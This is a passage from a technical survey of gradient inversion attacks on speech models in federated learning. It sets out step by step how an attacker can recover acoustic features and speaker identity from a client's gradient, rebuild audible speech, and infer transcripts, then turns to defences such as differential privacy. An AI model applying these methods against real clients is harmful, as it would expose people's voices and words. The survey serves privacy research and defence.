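Clients also have to run the checks. *No More Guessing* (2026), a malicious-server attack, still assumes that clients load whatever weights they receive. On a phone, the company that runs the server often also writes the client software. A built-in check would then help against an intruder or a rogue employee, but the company could remove it.

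A server can screen clients in a similar way. *FedLNS* (2026) compares changes in each client's normalisation layers with a record of earlier updates to catch clients that train a language model on falsified targets. This screening might also catch the tampered updates that Rashid and colleagues describe. It would not catch a client that waits until training ends, or one that only subtracts its own contribution, because both send ordinary updates.

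## Recovering speech features from a speech recogniser's gradient

A client that trains a speech recogniser needs to hide both the words spoken and the speaker's voice. In *A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training*, Dang, Thakkar and colleagues (2021) presented what they believed was the first attack to extract information about speech from a gradient. The attacker already knows the words, and reconstructs the recording's acoustic features to identify the speaker.

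### What changes when the input is a recording

DeepSpeech, the attacked recogniser, takes MFCCs as input. Each frame has 26 coefficients and there are about 50 frames a second, so a 2.5-second clip becomes a grid of roughly 125 by 26, or 3,250 numbers.

A recording, like a text, can be any length, so an attacker who matches gradients must first choose a number of frames. The transcript's length also varies. The recogniser applies the same weights at every time step, so the gradient with respect to those weights is a sum over all the frames, and a single 2.5-second clip acts as a batch of 125 examples, one per frame. The attacker also has no vocabulary to test the frames against.

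The loss causes a further problem because DeepSpeech's transcripts show which letters occur in a recording but not when, so the loss allows for every possible timing.

### CTC loss

This loss is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At each frame, the model gives a probability to every letter and to an extra symbol, the blank. A path chooses one symbol per frame. To turn a path into text, the software merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so the word "letter" needs a blank between its two t's. CTC adds up the probabilities of all the paths that produce the correct transcript:

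P(transcript) = Σ over matching paths ( p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T ),  loss = −ln P(transcript)

Here pₜ is the probability that the model gives to the path's symbol at frame t, and T is the number of frames.

Suppose the transcript is "cat", the clip has four frames, and the model's output is:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
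| t | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| blank | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Seven paths produce "cat". With a dash for the blank, they are:

| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| c c a t | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.216 |
| c a a t | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.216 |
| c a t t | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.144 |
| – c a t | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| c a t – | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.016 |
| c – a t | 0.8 × 0 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0 |
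| c a – t | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0 × 0.9 | 0 |

The total is 0.646, which gives a loss of about 0.44.

Listing the paths soon becomes impossible. The word "cat" has about 23 million paths in a one-second clip, and a 41-character transcript has roughly 10⁴⁸ in a 2.5-second clip. The forward-backward algorithm avoids listing them. It moves through the frames, keeping a running total for each point a path could have reached in the transcript, then does the same backwards from the end. The two sets of totals give the loss and its first derivatives, which are all that training requires.

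Gradient matching also requires the derivative of a gradient, which with CTC means differentiating twice through the forward-backward algorithm. These second derivatives exist, but Dang and colleagues found computing them intractable, and neither TensorFlow nor PyTorch provided them.

### Hessian-free gradient matching

The table of a function's second derivatives is its Hessian, and Dang and colleagues named their method for doing without it. It replaces calculation with trial and error:

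1. Fill the dummy input with random numbers between −1 and 1.
2. Draw 128 random directions, each of which has length one and changes only one frame.
3. Try a step in each direction separately. Compute the gradient that the changed input would produce with the known transcript, and measure its cosine distance from the client's gradient.
4. Keep the directions that lower the distance, add them together, and move the dummy input along the sum.
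5. Repeat. The step size starts at 1 and halves whenever 2,500 iterations reduce the distance by no more than 5%. Stop when it reaches 0.125.

If the current distance is 0.40 and four trial steps give 0.38, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.41, the attack takes the first and third steps together. It doesn't check that the combined step reduces the distance, and two helpful changes to the same frame could overshoot when combined.

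Each trial needs only an ordinary training gradient, so the method works with any loss that a client can train on. But it needs 128 of these gradients for every move. To save time, the researchers compared gradients only in the last layer, which has about 60,000 of DeepSpeech's 47 million weights. Even so, reconstructing one clip took three to six hours on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. They note that also matching other layers might improve the reconstruction.

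### Naming the speaker

The test used 600 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of read speech. The clips were one to four seconds long, with 100 in each half-second range. DeepSpeech had random starting weights, and each gradient came from a single clip.

To identify whose speech was reconstructed, the attacker needs public recordings of every possible speaker. A second model converts acoustic features into a speaker embedding, a vector meant to be similar for any two clips of the same person. The attacker had five recordings from each of 2,484 speakers and ranked the speakers by how closely their embeddings matched that of the reconstruction.

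With the reconstructed features, the identification model ranked the correct speaker first for 34% of the clips and in the top five for 51%. With the true features, the figures were 42% and 57%, so most of the misses came from the identification model rather than the reconstruction. Random guessing would be right 0.04% of the time.

The reconstructions identified speakers less accurately as clips got longer. On the shortest clips they did almost as well as the original audio, but on clips of 3.5 to 4 seconds the correct speaker ranked first only 24% of the time. Longer clips have more values to recover, and the frames in the middle were recovered least accurately. Dang and colleagues suspect DeepSpeech's recurrent layer, which carries information from frame to frame and may spread errors inwards from both ends. In one four-second example, the attack identified the wrong speaker even though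 the recovered spectrogram visibly resembled the original.

For batches, the researchers used the 200 clips that were one to two seconds long. They sorted the clips by length before grouping them, so those in each batch were about equally long.

| Source of the features | Speaker ranked first | Speaker in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 42% | 57% |
| Gradient of one clip | 40% | 55% |
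| Batch of 2 | 37% | 54% |
| Batch of 4 | 19% | 31% |
| Batch of 8 | 5% | 11% |

At a batch size of eight, the attack was still more than a hundred times better than chance, but an attacker could not rely on any one identification. The batch tests assumed that the attacker knew every clip's transcript and length. The attack kept part of its accuracy when the client took several local steps on one clip, but even light dropout or a little DP-SGD noise reduced its accuracy almost to nothing.

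An attacker who only wants to link updates to speakers may not need to reconstruct anything. In *Privacy Attacks for Automatic Speech Recognition Acoustic Models*, Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2021) compared recognisers that clients had adapted to their own voices, using about four minutes of speech each. The attacker runs the same 32 minutes of unrelated speech through the original model and an adapted one, and records how the outputs of a hidden layer differ. The mean and spread of these differences form a fingerprint of the speaker. When fingerprints were compared to decide whether two models came from the same person, the equal error rate, at which false matches and missed matches are equally common, was 0.86%.

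That figure isn't comparable with the 34%, because deciding whether two updates come from the same person is much easier than choosing among 2,484 people. The recognisers' input also included i-vectors, which summarise a speaker's voice. Tomashenko and colleagues suggest this could explain why the first hidden layer revealed so much.

### What the attacker had to know

Dang and colleagues gave the attacker the exact transcript and number of frames. They argue that identifying the speaker is still a serious breach, because the words could be as ordinary as "play music". In an appendix, they relaxed each assumption on 20 short clips, chosen because the main attack had ranked the correct speaker in the top five.

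| Length assumed by the attacker | Speaker ranked first | Speaker in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 90% | 100% |
| 1 frame too long | 60% | 90% |
| 5 frames too long | 50% | 80% |
| 5 frames too short | 45% | 70% |
| 10 frames too long | 35% | 55% |
| 10 frames too short | 20% | 40% |
| Twice the true length | 0% | 10% |
| Half the true length | 0% | 0% |

The clips averaged 74 frames, so the attack still works fairly well when the guessed length is off by a few per cent. The final gradient distance was lowest at the exact length and rose steadily as the guess got worse. An attacker could therefore try several lengths and keep the one with the lowest distance, though each attempt would add a few hours.

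The transcript matters much more. With a random transcript of the right length, the attack never placed the correct speaker in the top five, and the final gradient distance was at least about 2,000 times as large as with the true transcript. Dang and colleagues point out that this difference could reveal the words. An attacker with a list of likely phrases, such as common voice commands, could run the attack with each and keep the phrase that gives the smallest distance, but no such list exists for free conversation. Their experiments also compared the true transcript only with random ones, so it is unclear whether the distance would distinguish "call Anna" from "call Hannah".

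### Recovering the labels first

Later in 2021, the same group published *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training*, which addresses the missing transcript by extracting the labels from the gradient of the last layer. The method extends the observation in *iDLG* that, with cross-entropy loss, the output gradient of a single example is negative only at the correct class.

A recogniser that writes out a transcript makes many predictions per recording, and the last layer's gradient mixes their output gradients together. Suppose the vocabulary has four word pieces and the transcript contains the first two:

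| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 | Piece 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second prediction | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The attacker doesn't see these rows, but can find the space of all their weighted sums from a singular value decomposition of the gradient. For each word piece, the attacker uses linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of inequalities, to check whether that space contains a vector that is negative at that piece and nowhere else. Pieces 1 and 2 pass because the original rows are in the space. Pieces 3 and 4 fail because no weighted sum of the two rows is negative only at piece 3 or only at piece 4.

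The result is an unordered set of word pieces, like the one that an embedding table's gradient reveals. The researchers then used gradient matching to recover the full transcript. They tested the method on a recogniser with an attention-based encoder and decoder, a vocabulary of about 16,000 word pieces and cross-entropy loss.

The method can supply the words for that kind of recogniser, but probably not for DeepSpeech. The test works only when there are fewer labels than classes, because otherwise the weighted sums can fill the whole space and every class passes. DeepSpeech has only 29 classes (the letters, a space, an apostrophe and the blank) and makes a prediction at every frame, about 125 times in an average test clip. CTC also breaks the rule about signs. At each frame, a symbol's output gradient is its predicted probability minus the share of the total path probability that passes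 through it, which can be negative for several symbols at once. The speaker attack and the label attack therefore don't combine into one that starts from a DeepSpeech gradient alone.

### Evidence from other time series

Like speech features, electricity readings are continuous values in time order, so attacks on them can show which parts of the speech result might hold more widely. In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked small models that predict a household's or building's future electricity use from its recent use, along with one that predicts air quality. In the main electricity dataset, each example had 96 past 15-minute readings as input and the next 96 as the target, and the attacker has to recover both.

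They first tried existing attacks and found that total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring values that is commonly used in image attacks, made the recovered inputs worse. A light penalty on the inputs raised their error from 0.002 to 0.029 on one dataset and from 0.016 to 0.170 on another, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. Consumption can jump when someone switches on an oven, so neighbouring readings often differ a lot. Mel-spectrograms change more gradually, which may be why Li and colleagues could still use total variation on speech.

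Cosine distance also did badly at recovering the targets, because it ignores the size of the gradient, which in a forecasting model depends on how far the prediction was from the target. This weakness matters less in the attack on DeepSpeech, where the target is the transcript and the attacker already has it.

*TS-Inverse* uses the L1 distance and adds three penalties suited to the data. The first penalises differences between readings a full cycle apart, such as a day. The second penalises departures from a straight-line trend. The third keeps the reconstruction within a plausible range, which a separate model trained on similar data predicts from the gradient. When the batch size is one, the attack can also compute the targets directly, because the last layer's bias gradient is proportional to the prediction minus the target.

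The attack recovered single inputs almost perfectly from simple fully connected and convolutional models. Temporal convolutional networks, which use dropout and look further back in time, were harder to attack. On London smart-meter data, the error for these networks was 0.194, compared with 0.743 for the best earlier attack. Recovery was less accurate with larger batches. On the main electricity dataset, the error without penalties rose from 0.081 for one example to 0.554 for four. Adding all three penalties reduced the error for four examples to 0.124, though that figure comes from only two runs. This improvement would not carry over to speech features without changes, because they have no daily cycle to exploit.

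Attacks on models built entirely from gated recurrent units (GRUs), which carry a memory from one time step to the next, recovered only the general trend. Meijer and colleagues attribute this to GRUs discarding information, so that many different inputs lead to the same internal state. But recurrence isn't a sufficient defence, since Dang and colleagues recovered features through DeepSpeech's recurrent layer. DeepSpeech produces an output for every frame, and CTC uses them all, so each frame affects the gradient fairly directly. A forecasting model that condenses a whole day into one state before predicting gives the attacker less information.

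### Why the span test does not find the frames

The span test recovers text almost exactly, and its algebra also applies to speech. If 100 frames enter a layer as vectors with more than 100 entries each, an attacker can normally use the weight gradient to find the subspace containing them all. Nobody seems to have published a test on speech, so any conclusion about how well the method works there is an inference.

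In the small example of the span test, the attacker learned that both token embeddings lay in the plane where p + q = r. This narrowed down the possible tokens because few vocabulary entries lie in that plane. If the same two vectors were frames of sound, every point in the plane would be a possible frame, including (0.5, 0.5, 1), (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) and infinitely many others. The stricter test that Bouros and Liavas derived from the bias gradient would reduce the plane to a line, which still has infinitely many points.

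The subspace makes the problem smaller. Suppose a two-second clip enters a layer as 100 vectors of 768 numbers each. The attacker would normally have 76,800 numbers to find. If every vector is a mixture of 100 known directions, only 100 × 100 = 10,000 mixing coefficients remain. The subspace does not determine these coefficients, so *SPEAR* and *SPEAR++* use the pattern of zeros left by ReLU units to find them. *SPEAR* could efficiently separate about 25 inputs, far fewer than the clip's 100 frames, so only *SPEAR++* would have much chance.

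*TIGER* has the same problem, even though it searches continuously for vectors near the subspace. It too finishes by replacing each vector with the nearest token embedding, a step that has no equivalent for sound.

The approach Bouros and Liavas used on images, which are continuous like speech features, is probably more promising. They keep gradient matching and use the subspace to guide it. One version of their attack adjusts only the mixing coefficients, so the dummy inputs stay in the subspace. The other lets the inputs leave the subspace but penalises their distance from it. Both versions also penalise intermediate values that fall outside the subspaces of later layers. The attack often did as well or better when the attacker moderately overestimated the batch size, provided they could recognise and discard the poor reconstructions. For speech, the corresponding quantity is the number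 of frames, which Dang and colleagues also found safer to overestimate than to underestimate.

In some recognisers, overlap between inputs may give the attacker an extra clue. DeepSpeech takes each frame together with its neighbours, so consecutive inputs to its first layer share most of their values. Only some mixtures would have that overlap, so checking for it might rule out many of the false solutions. No published attack appears to use this overlap.

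### Transformer recognisers

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published attack that reconstructs speech from the gradient of a transformer recogniser. The recent reconstruction attacks on audio all target small convolutional networks. *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders* (2024) applied *iDLG* to recordings of disordered speech, with a version of LeNet, a very small image network, as the diagnostic model. Zeng and Rudzicz (2025), in *How to Recover Long Audio Sequences Through Gradient Inversion Attack*, recovered clips of up to 139 seconds, but the models they attacked were classifiers with a few convolutional layers, which did not use CTC loss or produce transcripts.

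The closest work on transformers, *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025), infers traits such as a speaker's accent but does not reconstruct the speech. It uses the weight changes of three widely used speech models, Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Whisper. This gap may exist partly because federated training of large recognisers is new. *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2025) describes the area as largely unexplored because large transformers are hard to train this way.

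The absence of such attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety, and Whisper's design suggests a specific risk. Its encoder processes the sound, and its decoder writes the transcript one token at a time. During training, the decoder receives the true transcript as input. If a client fine-tunes the decoder and sends its gradient, the span test should in principle recover the words as it does from GPT-2, because the tokens come from a finite vocabulary and pass through ordinary attention layers. The attacker could then use the transcript, which Dang and colleagues had to assume was known, to search for the voice. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT have no such decoder. Developers usually fine-tune them for transcription with CTC, so the words never enter the model as tokens.

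## Turning recovered features back into audible speech

An attack on an image model is complete once it recovers the pixels, but an attack that recovers acoustic features from a speech model must still convert them into a waveform to produce audible speech. Dang and colleagues used their Hessian-free gradient matching to recover MFCCs and stopped there, because they could identify speakers directly from those features. Li and colleagues added a second stage that converts the features into a waveform.

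### From bands of energy to a waveform

A mel-spectrogram lacks two things that the attacker has to estimate: the strength of each separate frequency and the phase.

In Li and colleagues' set-up, each frame of the mel-spectrogram combines 257 frequencies into 32 bands. If s lists the strengths of the frequencies and F is the table of weights that defines the bands, the frame is m = F·s. The attacker knows F, because it is a standard part of the software, and looks for the s that solves

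minimise ‖F·s − m‖², with no entry of s below zero

This is a least-squares problem with 32 equations and 257 unknowns, so many answers fit equally well. Take a smaller case with three frequencies and two bands, in which the middle frequency counts half towards each band:

| | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Band 1 | Band 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sound | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
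| Another fit | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Another fit | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The two band values don't show the original's peak at frequency 2. In speech, narrow peaks like this come from the pitch of the voice, while the broad shape that distinguishes one vowel from another survives the banding fairly well.

Li and colleagues estimated the phase with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which relies on the overlap between frames. Each of their frames was 2,048 samples long and started 512 samples after the one before, so neighbouring frames shared three-quarters of their samples and their phases had to be consistent. Baoueb, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *GLA-Grad++*, describe the algorithm as follows:

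1. Give every frequency in every frame a random phase.
2. Convert the frames into a single waveform. The overlapping parts disagree at first, so the result is a compromise between them.
3. Compute the strengths and phases of this new waveform.
4. Keep the new phases, but put the known strengths back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the waveform settles.

The algorithm only reaches a local minimum, so the final waveform may fit the strengths imperfectly. Baoueb and colleagues also tested a system that combines Griffin-Lim with a neural network, and found that replacing its estimated phases with the true ones improved the sound more than replacing its estimated strengths.

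With MFCCs, the attacker must first apply the inverse cosine transform to get the band energies in decibels, then convert these to ordinary energies. Li and colleagues kept 32 coefficients from 128 bands, which discarded the finest differences between bands.

### Measuring the sound

Comparing two waveforms sample by sample is a poor test of how alike they sound. The waves (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), each repeated many times, are the same tone with a small delay. Their mean squared error is 1, whereas the error between either wave and silence is 0.5. Researchers therefore also use measures that better match what a listener would notice.

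PESQ predicts how listeners would rate the quality of a degraded recording by comparing it with the original. Scores run from −0.5 to 4.5, where higher is better. The standards body ITU-T defined the metric in *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), an international standard for narrow-band telephone calls and speech compression. ITU-T deleted the standard as out of date in January 2024 and now points to a successor, but speech researchers still report PESQ scores.

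STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) estimates how easy the words are to understand. Taal, Hendriks and colleagues (2011), in *An Algorithm for Intelligibility Prediction of Time–Frequency Weighted Noisy Speech*, compute it by splitting the original recording and the copy into 15 frequency bands and measuring how each band's loudness rises and falls over stretches of 384 milliseconds. The score is the average correlation between the two recordings. If a band's loudness goes 1, 2, 3 in the original and 2, 4, 6 in the copy, the correlation is perfect, as it should be, because a change of volume doesn't make speech harder to understand.

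In three listening tests, the correlation between STOI and listeners' results was above 0.9, but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that people understand 80% of the words. At the same STOI, listeners in those tests understood slightly more of the Danish sentences, which used a small fixed set of words, than of the English ones.

Speaker verification tests whether two recordings come from the same person. They pass if the cosine similarity of their speaker embeddings exceeds a threshold.

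### One-second commands

Li and colleagues attacked a keyword spotter, a small model that recognises single spoken commands. It had two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and distinguished ten words such as "yes", "stop" and "left". Each client computed one gradient on one recording. For each recording, the attacker ran gradient matching twice, for 8,000 steps each time, using squared distance and a light total-variation penalty, and kept the better result.

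The test covered 400 recordings. The table compares audio rebuilt from the features the attack recovered with audio rebuilt from the true features, which shows the best the second stage could do.

| | Mel-spectrogram: true | Mel-spectrogram: recovered | MFCC: true | MFCC: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 2.11 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 1.39 |
| STOI | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Passes as the same speaker as the original | – | 90.5% | – | 2.5% |
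| Passes as the same speaker as the sound from true features | – | 99.25% | – | 16% |

With mel-spectrograms, the attack recovered the features almost perfectly from the gradient, and nearly all the damage to the sound came from converting them back to audio. The model was easy to attack because it has about 1.6 million weights, while the input is a grid of about 1,000 numbers. With one recording per gradient, dividing the first fully connected layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient would also give the layer's exact input, which is 12,544 numbers computed from that grid.

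The ceiling of 0.81 is probably due to the coarse features. Baoueb and colleagues used 128 bands instead of 32 and spaced frames about 13 milliseconds apart instead of 32 milliseconds. With these finer features, Griffin-Lim alone reached a STOI of 0.97 to 0.99 on longer recordings. A client that trains on finer features may therefore give the attacker clearer sound, as long as the attack can still recover the larger number of feature values.

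In this test, the intelligibility score is a poor measure of whether the words stay secret, because the label is the spoken word. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker first reads the label from the gradient, as *iDLG* does. The attacker therefore knows that someone said "stop" before reconstructing any sound, and gains the speaker's voice from the reconstruction.

The 90.5% is strong evidence that the voice survives, but Li and colleagues compared each reconstruction with the recording it came from, which favours a match. An attacker trying to identify someone would have a different recording of that person, with other words and perhaps another microphone. They also don't report how often recordings of two different people pass the same check.

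### Why the MFCC attack did worse

Speech rebuilt from true MFCCs sounded almost as good as speech rebuilt from true mel-spectrograms, so the fall in STOI from 0.79 to 0.43 must come from errors in the recovered coefficients. Li and colleagues suggest that the coefficients are harder to recover because their decibel scale and wide variation make them sensitive to small disturbances.

The conversion then magnifies those errors. The inverse cosine transform spreads an error in one coefficient across all the bands in its frame, and converting decibels back to energy turns an additive error into a multiplicative one. A band that is off by 10 decibels has either ten times or one-tenth the correct energy, and at 20 decibels the factor is a hundred.

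Some of the gap may be due to this particular attack. Its total-variation penalty pushes neighbouring values together, which suits the bands of a mel-spectrogram, but neighbouring MFCCs describe different patterns and need not be similar. Li and colleagues also normalised the MFCCs before training, shifting and scaling each coefficient to an average of zero and a variance of one. The attacker would have to undo this without knowing the original averages, and Li and colleagues don't explain how.

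The attack's mean squared error of 5,702 is also puzzling, because guessing zero for every normalised coefficient would give an error of about 1. Either the search ended far from the correct values, or the researchers measured the error on unnormalised coefficients, which can run into the hundreds. If the search also used unnormalised values, it may have stopped too early. Its optimiser, Adam, moves each value by roughly the learning rate of 0.01 per step, so 8,000 steps could shift a coefficient by only about 80.

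Other evidence suggests that MFCCs are not safe in themselves. Dang and colleagues recovered DeepSpeech's MFCCs well enough to identify many of the speakers. Ovi and Gangopadhyay (2024) report in *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Acoustic Signals* that their attack extracts the audio input whether the client used mel-spectrograms or MFCCs.

That second report is weak support. According to Zeng and Rudzicz, both it and Li and colleagues' study got better results from mel-spectrograms than from MFCCs, so the two disagree less than they appear to. The earlier attack also does badly in the results Zeng and Rudzicz list for comparison, where the cosine similarity between recovered and original mel-spectrograms is 0.29 on spoken digits and 0.13 on city noises (1 would be perfect). The publisher, IEEE, has withheld *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Acoustic Signals* from distribution because nobody presented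 it at the conference. This is no judgement on the results, but it makes them harder to check.

### Recordings of up to 139 seconds

People say far more in a minute of conversation than in a one-second command. Zeng and Rudzicz set out to recover longer recordings, and report doing so for clips of up to 139 seconds. Their attack works in three phases:

1. Work out the height and width of the client's mel-spectrogram from the shape of the model's weights.
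2. Divide a dummy spectrogram of that size into segments, and recover each by gradient matching.
3. Join the segments in order, then convert the whole to sound with Griffin-Lim and filter out high-frequency noise.

For single clips, the average cosine similarity between the recovered and original mel-spectrograms was at least 0.96 on all five datasets. The similarity was 0.99 for the 139-second clip from CommonVoice, a collection of volunteers' recordings.

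They also attacked batches, and had the speech recogniser Whisper transcribe the original and recovered sound. The word error rate counts the words that the second transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the first. If "please call me at noon" comes back as "please tall me noon", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 2/5, or 0.4. The results for the largest batches were:

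| Dataset | Batch size | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | Stated probability of same speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMNIST (digits) | 32 | – | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Speech Commands | 32 | – | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| CommonVoice | 16 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| LibriSpeech | 16 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The error rates varied a lot from clip to clip, with standard deviations of 0.25 on CommonVoice and 0.39 on LibriSpeech. Some clips must have come out nearly word for word and others mostly wrong. Whisper can also output plausible words when the sound is unclear, so a human listener might make fewer or more errors.

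The probabilities in the last column overstate how well the voices were preserved. All four match the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−2s)), where s is the similarity, to within about 0.002. If that is how Zeng and Rudzicz computed them, two unrelated voices with a similarity of zero would get a probability of 0.5, not far below LibriSpeech's 0.61. Li and colleagues used the same verification model, and their scores and pass rates fit a similarity threshold of about 0.25. LibriSpeech's average similarity of 0.23 would be just below that threshold.

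Zeng and Rudzicz report no word error rate or speaker score for the 139-second clip. They give a waveform error of 0.023 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which means the original has about 10,000 times the power of the error. These figures can't both be right for an ordinary recording, because together they imply a signal power of about 235, and samples normally lie between −1 and 1, which limits the power to 1. Perhaps Zeng and Rudzicz computed the signal-to-noise ratio on the spectrogram rather than the waveform.

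Their advantage over Li and colleagues also depends on the measure. On Speech Commands, they list a waveform error of 0.010 for their own attack and 0.027 for the older one, but Li and colleagues had reported 0.0095.

### What the attacker would need

The objective that Zeng and Rudzicz print for batches has three parts. With B for the client's private segments and B̂ for the attacker's guess, it reads

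‖gradient of B̂ − gradient of B‖² + λ₁ · ‖F(B̂) − F(B)‖² + λ₂ · roughness of B̂

The first term of the objective is ordinary gradient matching, since the client sends the gradient computed on its private data B. The third is total variation. The second compares the Fourier transform of the guess with F(B), the Fourier transform of the private data, which an attacker could compute only if they already had the recordings.

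The Fourier transform does not hide the private data. For a pair of numbers (a, b), it gives (a + b, a − b). If the private pair is (3, 1) and the guess is (2, 1), the transforms are (4, 2) and (3, 1). The squared distance is 1 before the transform and 2 after it, and it would double for any other pair too. Longer transforms multiply the squared distance by a different constant, but it still reaches zero only when the guess equals the private data. An optimiser could therefore recover the recordings from the middle term alone, without any gradient.

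This contradicts the paper's assumption that the attacker has only the model's architecture and the shared gradients. Two smaller details have the same problem. The method rescales each segment by its private minimum and maximum, which the attacker would need to restore the volume. The formula also computes the client's gradient with the attacker's dummy label, but a real client would use the true label.

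The formula may be a misprint, and the experiments may have used something an attacker could compute. But one result is still hard to explain by gradient matching. On Speech Commands, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 24 decibels for batches of 8 to 36 for batches of 32, although averaging more recordings into one gradient should make each harder to recover. A term that compares every segment directly with its original would not be affected by that averaging.

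The single-clip results don't use this objective. Zeng and Rudzicz recover the segments in parallel, adjusting each until its gradient resembles the observed one. This works only if the attacker has a separate gradient for each segment, but a client that trains on a whole recording sends one gradient for all of it. Suppose a clip has two segments whose own gradients would be (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the client sends their average, (1, 1). An attacker who adjusts one dummy segment until its gradient is (1, 1) will recover neither original segment.

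One gradient also contains too little information to determine the mel-spectrogram of the paper's longest LibriSpeech clip, which lasts 35 seconds. At 16,000 samples per second, that spectrogram has about 1,090 frames of 128 values, or 140,000 unknown numbers. The model's four convolutional layers have only about 11,000 weights. The paper also mentions a final fully connected layer, and for a single clip its gradient could reveal the roughly 105,000 numbers entering it. Together these give only 116,000 values, so the attack would have to fill in the rest from assumptions such as smoothness. A segment of a few seconds has few enough unknowns to avoid this problem.

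If the client did send a gradient for each segment, the 139-second result is many short recoveries placed end to end. That would still be a serious leak, but it wouldn't show that an attacker can recover two minutes of speech from one gradient. A client that cuts recordings into short windows would also normally average the gradients of many windows before sending them. The batch error rates of 0.19 and 0.41 can't be used to estimate the risk until someone reproduces them without the middle term. Li and colleagues' result on one-second commands is therefore still the firmest evidence that a gradient can yield recognisable sound.

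### Neural vocoders and other sources of detail

No stronger attack on speech seems to have followed in 2026. An attacker could still improve the second stage alone, and Li and colleagues propose doing so with a neural vocoder, a network trained to turn acoustic features into speech. Its training on speech lets it supply likely phases and fine pitch detail, whereas Griffin-Lim relies only on the overlap between frames.

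In Baoueb and colleagues' tests on two collections of read speech, Griffin-Lim outperformed a fast six-step version of the neural vocoder WaveGrad. Griffin-Lim scored 3.78 and 3.82 on PESQ, compared with 3.60 and 3.45 for WaveGrad, and also scored higher on STOI. Using Griffin-Lim's output to guide WaveGrad's first steps gave the best PESQ, at 3.89 and 3.83, but slightly lower STOI than Griffin-Lim alone. These results don't support the view in *The Talking Robot* (2026), a paper on sending speech between robots, that Griffin-Lim is a worst case that any neural vocoder would improve on.

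Vocoders may help more when the recovered features contain errors. HiFi-GAN, a common choice, tolerates moderate errors in its input, according to *Ultra-Low-Bitrate Mel-Spectrogram-based Neural Speech Coding with Flow-Matching-based Refinement and Vocoding-driven Reconstruction* (2026). *A Neural Denoising Vocoder for Clean Waveform Generation from Noisy Mel-Spectrogram* (2024) presents a network that turns noisy mel-spectrograms into clean speech better than HiFi-GAN trained for the same task. Some vocoders also accept MFCCs, according to the review *Generative Adversarial Network based Voice Conversion* (2025). None of these papers tests features recovered from a gradient, and the errors in such features may be quite different from background noise.

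A reconstruction can sound natural without being accurate. In *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?*, Glytsos and McFee (2026) rebuilt five-second pieces of instrumental music from the embeddings of several audio models, using a generator that can produce realistic music by itself. The result was closer to its own original than to any of some 26,000 other tracks 89% of the time for the most detailed embeddings, but only 0.4% of the time for the most compressed ones. Even in the compressed case, automatic descriptions of the music agreed with the original on 73% of their tags. The reconstructions kept the instruments and texture but often didn't match the exact pitch and timing.

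A vocoder given poor features could produce a clear voice that belongs to nobody in the client's data, just as FILM produced fluent sentences with wrong dates. In both cases, an attacker would struggle to tell which details came from the gradient.

Other data that the client trains on at the same time could provide real information about the speech. *Mutual Gradient Inversion* (2024) attacks models that take several types of signal at once, and uses what the signals have in common, such as a shared label, to help recover each one. It recovered the data better than attacks that treat each type separately. *Images in Motion?* (2025) has begun to study leakage from video. In principle, a video's soundtrack and the speaker's lip movements could each help recover the other, but nobody appears to have tested this.

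## Defences: noise, pruning, dropout and frozen layers

Nearly all the attacks on text and speech start from the update a client sends, so the obvious defence is to change the update. A client can add random noise to it, delete most of its entries, switch off random parts of the network while computing it, or freeze some layers so that they produce no gradient. Only noise can come with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. The other changes have stopped particular attacks, but later attacks have often got round them.

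### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect what an observer sees. Shoemate, Jett and colleagues (2022), in *Sotto Voce*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

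δ is a tiny allowance, such as one in a million. If we ignore it, an ε of 1 means that no output can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the person's data as without. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a certain message was in the data could end up at most 73% sure. At an ε of 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the same attacker could in principle end up 99.995% sure.

DP-SGD applies this to training. In each step, the client:

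1. Computes a separate gradient for each example.
2. Shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Adds the gradients together, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry.
4. Divides by the batch size and adds the step's privacy cost to a running total.

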